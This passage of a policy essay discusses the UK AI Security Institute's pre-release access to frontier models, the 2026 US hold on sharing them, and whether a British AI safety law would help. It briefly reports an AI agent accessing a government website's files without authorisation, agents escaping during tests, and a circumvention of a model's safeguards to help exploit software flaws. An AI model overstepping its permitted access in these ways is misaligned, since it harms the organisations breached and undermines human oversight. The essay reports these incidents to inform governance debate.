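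The amendments could still be useful. Ministers want the bill to deal with loss of control, and want somebody to review serious AI incidents properly. But the bill exists to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. New duties would probably fall mainly on the organisations that run these services, and would apply to a developer whose agent escaped during a test only if Parliament chose to include such developers. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the value of mandatory reporting would depend on who had to report, what counted as "frontier" and how the law defined an incident.

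An incident in Australia shows why the definitions matter. An OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines accessed files on a government website without authorisation. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records. Baker noted that the breach took months to detect and disclose. A duty to report within 24 hours does little good if the developer does not notice the breach, so she wanted companies to monitor agents as they work. Narayan thought a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable".

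Most of the other October measures concerned preparation. Officials are to work out how to contain an incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Narayan also told developers, as quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system". *Guardrails for Growth* would give a regulator the power to enforce this sensible rule, which in October Narayan could only ask developers to follow.

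### Early quarrels over access

AISI's access to unreleased models has depended on companies' goodwill from the beginning. Their promise at Bletchley Park to support independent evaluation did not specify how early AISI would see a model, which version it would get, or what would happen if a company refused.

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let AISI test their models before release. Their promise was so loose that it is hard to say whether they broke it. AISI was also only a few months old, and both sides were still learning how to test a valuable model without exposing it to theft.

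AISI's access to models improved in the summer of 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saying that the company had worked with AISI to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. The American institute got similar access in August, also through non-binding agreements. For the next two years, the main uncertainty about AISI's access was whether the companies would keep cooperating, but in 2026 it became clear that the White House could also affect it.

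### The American hold

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help people find and exploit software flaws, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models from all users. Starmer, in his last weeks as prime minister, asked for an exemption, but a source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment. When the US administration eased the restrictions a few weeks later, Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that it had approved.

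Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, again to selected partners, without first giving AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time an Anthropic model had reached its users without a British test. Comparable American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic's only public explanation was that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include others.

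Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and wrote that its "trusted relationships" still gave it access to models representing the industry's main advances (Mint). This fairly described most of AISI's work, but Anthropic had been one of its closest partners.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and to go first "because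 they're American companies".

The security argument has some force. A model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever gets it first, so a government would want time to repair its own systems. But this argument justifies a short delay better than an open-ended one, because AISI's tests also help developers find and fix weaknesses.

The official added that this had been American policy for every new frontier model. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, called it a change of policy. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier. The two accounts are consistent only if American testers had already finished with that model, or if the policy had been applied less strictly in practice.

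The June ban and the September request look like parts of one policy, under which the most capable American models go to Americans first. The request became public two days after Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the UN, and in the same week that Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". But Washington is unlikely to have been punishing Burnham for the speech, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks before he gave it.

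### How access resumed

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request after lobbying by Narayan (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", and said that British officials had spent weeks talking to Washington and the companies. Some of those talks took place at the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland.

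Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The date of the White House's request is not public, so the hold may have lasted longer. By the time Narayan spoke, AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks.

Neither government has published terms for the restored access. The Indian Express describes the arrangements as voluntary agreements with the developers, under which AISI sees models before deployment. This is the same basis as before. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing the Telegraph, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the companies covered. It is unclear whether American agencies still see models first, or whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

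Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing their models. The evidence is better for OpenAI, because AISI's letter to Burnham at the end of November included results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan was also cautious about the future, saying that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

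### Would a law have helped?

After the loss of Mythos 5.1, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute which depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. However, a British law requiring testing would probably not have given AISI access to this particular model.

Britain can require companies to submit their models for testing if they want to do business there. This works only if a company plans to offer its model in Britain and its own government lets it comply. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and the White House wanted its own agencies to go first. If British and American orders had conflicted, Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed the American ones.

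The European Union, a rough comparison for Britain, has binding rules on powerful models. Yet its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its experience is not a proper test of the law, but it suggests that a large market and strict rules are not enough to get a foreign agency early access to an American model.

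A law would help much more in ordinary cases. If a company offered a model in Britain without showing it to AISI, or ignored a serious flaw that AISI had found, a regulator could keep the model off the British market. The regulator could also require a report when a developer's agent attacked a British organisation. These powers would cover most of what the business committee wants. The White House would also have less reason to object to a rule about products on sale in Britain than to one about models that Anthropic has not released.

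Legislation could still lead companies to give AISI less access. They now let it test models without the safeguards on the public versions, and have agreed not to keep logs of its tests. If a statute set out exactly what they had to provide, their lawyers might advise them to provide only that. A law could reduce this risk by setting a minimum and leaving the voluntary agreements in place.

The cost in investment is harder to estimate. A column in The National (2026) suggested in April that Trump had frozen talks on the September 2025 technology deal because he disliked Britain's digital services tax and food safety rules. American companies had promised £31 billion under that deal. If so, he might well do the same over a law aimed at American AI companies. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, has suggested that Britain would get American software earlier if it did not regulate online speech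 as it does. But The National's column also mentions Britain's high electricity prices, which would deter investors whatever Parliament did about AI.

The business committee takes the opposite view of the economics. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that firms will adopt AI more readily if they trust it. The £400 billion is the possible gain from AI in general, not from a safety law, so it supports the committee's case only if fear of unsafe AI is a major reason firms hold back.

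The argument about losing goodwill is weaker because OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules, with independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that rich companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than their rivals, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to support them. Even so, a British minister can hardly claim that every leading developer would leave over mandatory rules when OpenAI has asked for them.

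Britain also lost access twice in 2026 despite having no law on frontier models, so holding back from legislation did not protect it. Goodwill did not win Starmer an exemption in June. It may have helped Narayan to restore access in October, and defenders of the voluntary approach could argue that the White House might have ignored a country it was quarrelling with.

A British law would add modestly to the country's credibility. The EU and California already have rules for large developers and do not need a British example, and a British act is unlikely to change American or Chinese policy. The law would matter more to G20 members such as Brazil and Indonesia, which might otherwise suspect that Britain wants rules mainly for others. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in the explanations governments feel obliged to give, and Britain now has to explain why it has not adopted its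 own principles. Wanting an international agreement first is a respectable explanation in December 2026, but it will be much less convincing if Burnham arrives in Manchester without even a draft bill.

On balance, a narrow law would be better than waiting. It could cover incident reports, independent checks and the power to keep a dangerous model off the British market. Ministers would still need diplomacy to gain access to models like Mythos 5.1, because an act of Parliament cannot oblige the White House to share them.

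### Britain's assets

Google DeepMind, one of the world's few leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London. In a speech to AI Fringe in autumn 2023, Sunak's technology secretary cited its prediction of the structures of 200 million proteins as an example of British success. Yet three years later The Indian Express could describe Britain as "not home to any major AI developers", because DeepMind belongs to Google.

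Google's ownership of DeepMind limits how much Britain gains from the company. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government evaluate their new models before release (The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026)). Britain has legal authority over DeepMind's London office and staff that it lacks over a laboratory in San Francisco, and could use it to require reports of dangerous incidents, for example. But if Britain used this authority heavily, Google could move the most sensitive work to California. DeepMind's presence therefore gives Britain good contacts and some influence, but not control.

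AISI's expertise is a more dependable asset, partly because its American counterpart is struggling. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next lasted a few months. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than the American body. American companies that want a thorough government test therefore have a practical reason to go to AISI.

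Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, doubts that this will last. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. To a government with that view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. His forecast may be too pessimistic, given that Washington reversed its request within weeks. But AISI needs new models to test to keep its skills current, so if it lost access for long, it would eventually lose much of its expertise too.

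Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more optimistic, arguing that AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. The hold of September 2026 partly supports them, since it showed that the Americans regard AISI as a foreign body rather than a branch of their own system. But it also showed how much AISI depends on the United States. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in July that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

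AISI can do some useful work without anyone's permission. It can test any openly released model, including Chinese ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want it to invest in verification, the methods for checking a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system. The government said in October that it would set out support for this field in the coming months. If the United States and China ever agree to limits on AI, each will want proof that the other is keeping to them, but neither will want to hand over its own models in exchange. If Britain developed methods that solved this problem, it would be useful to both countries even when AISI could not get the newest American model.
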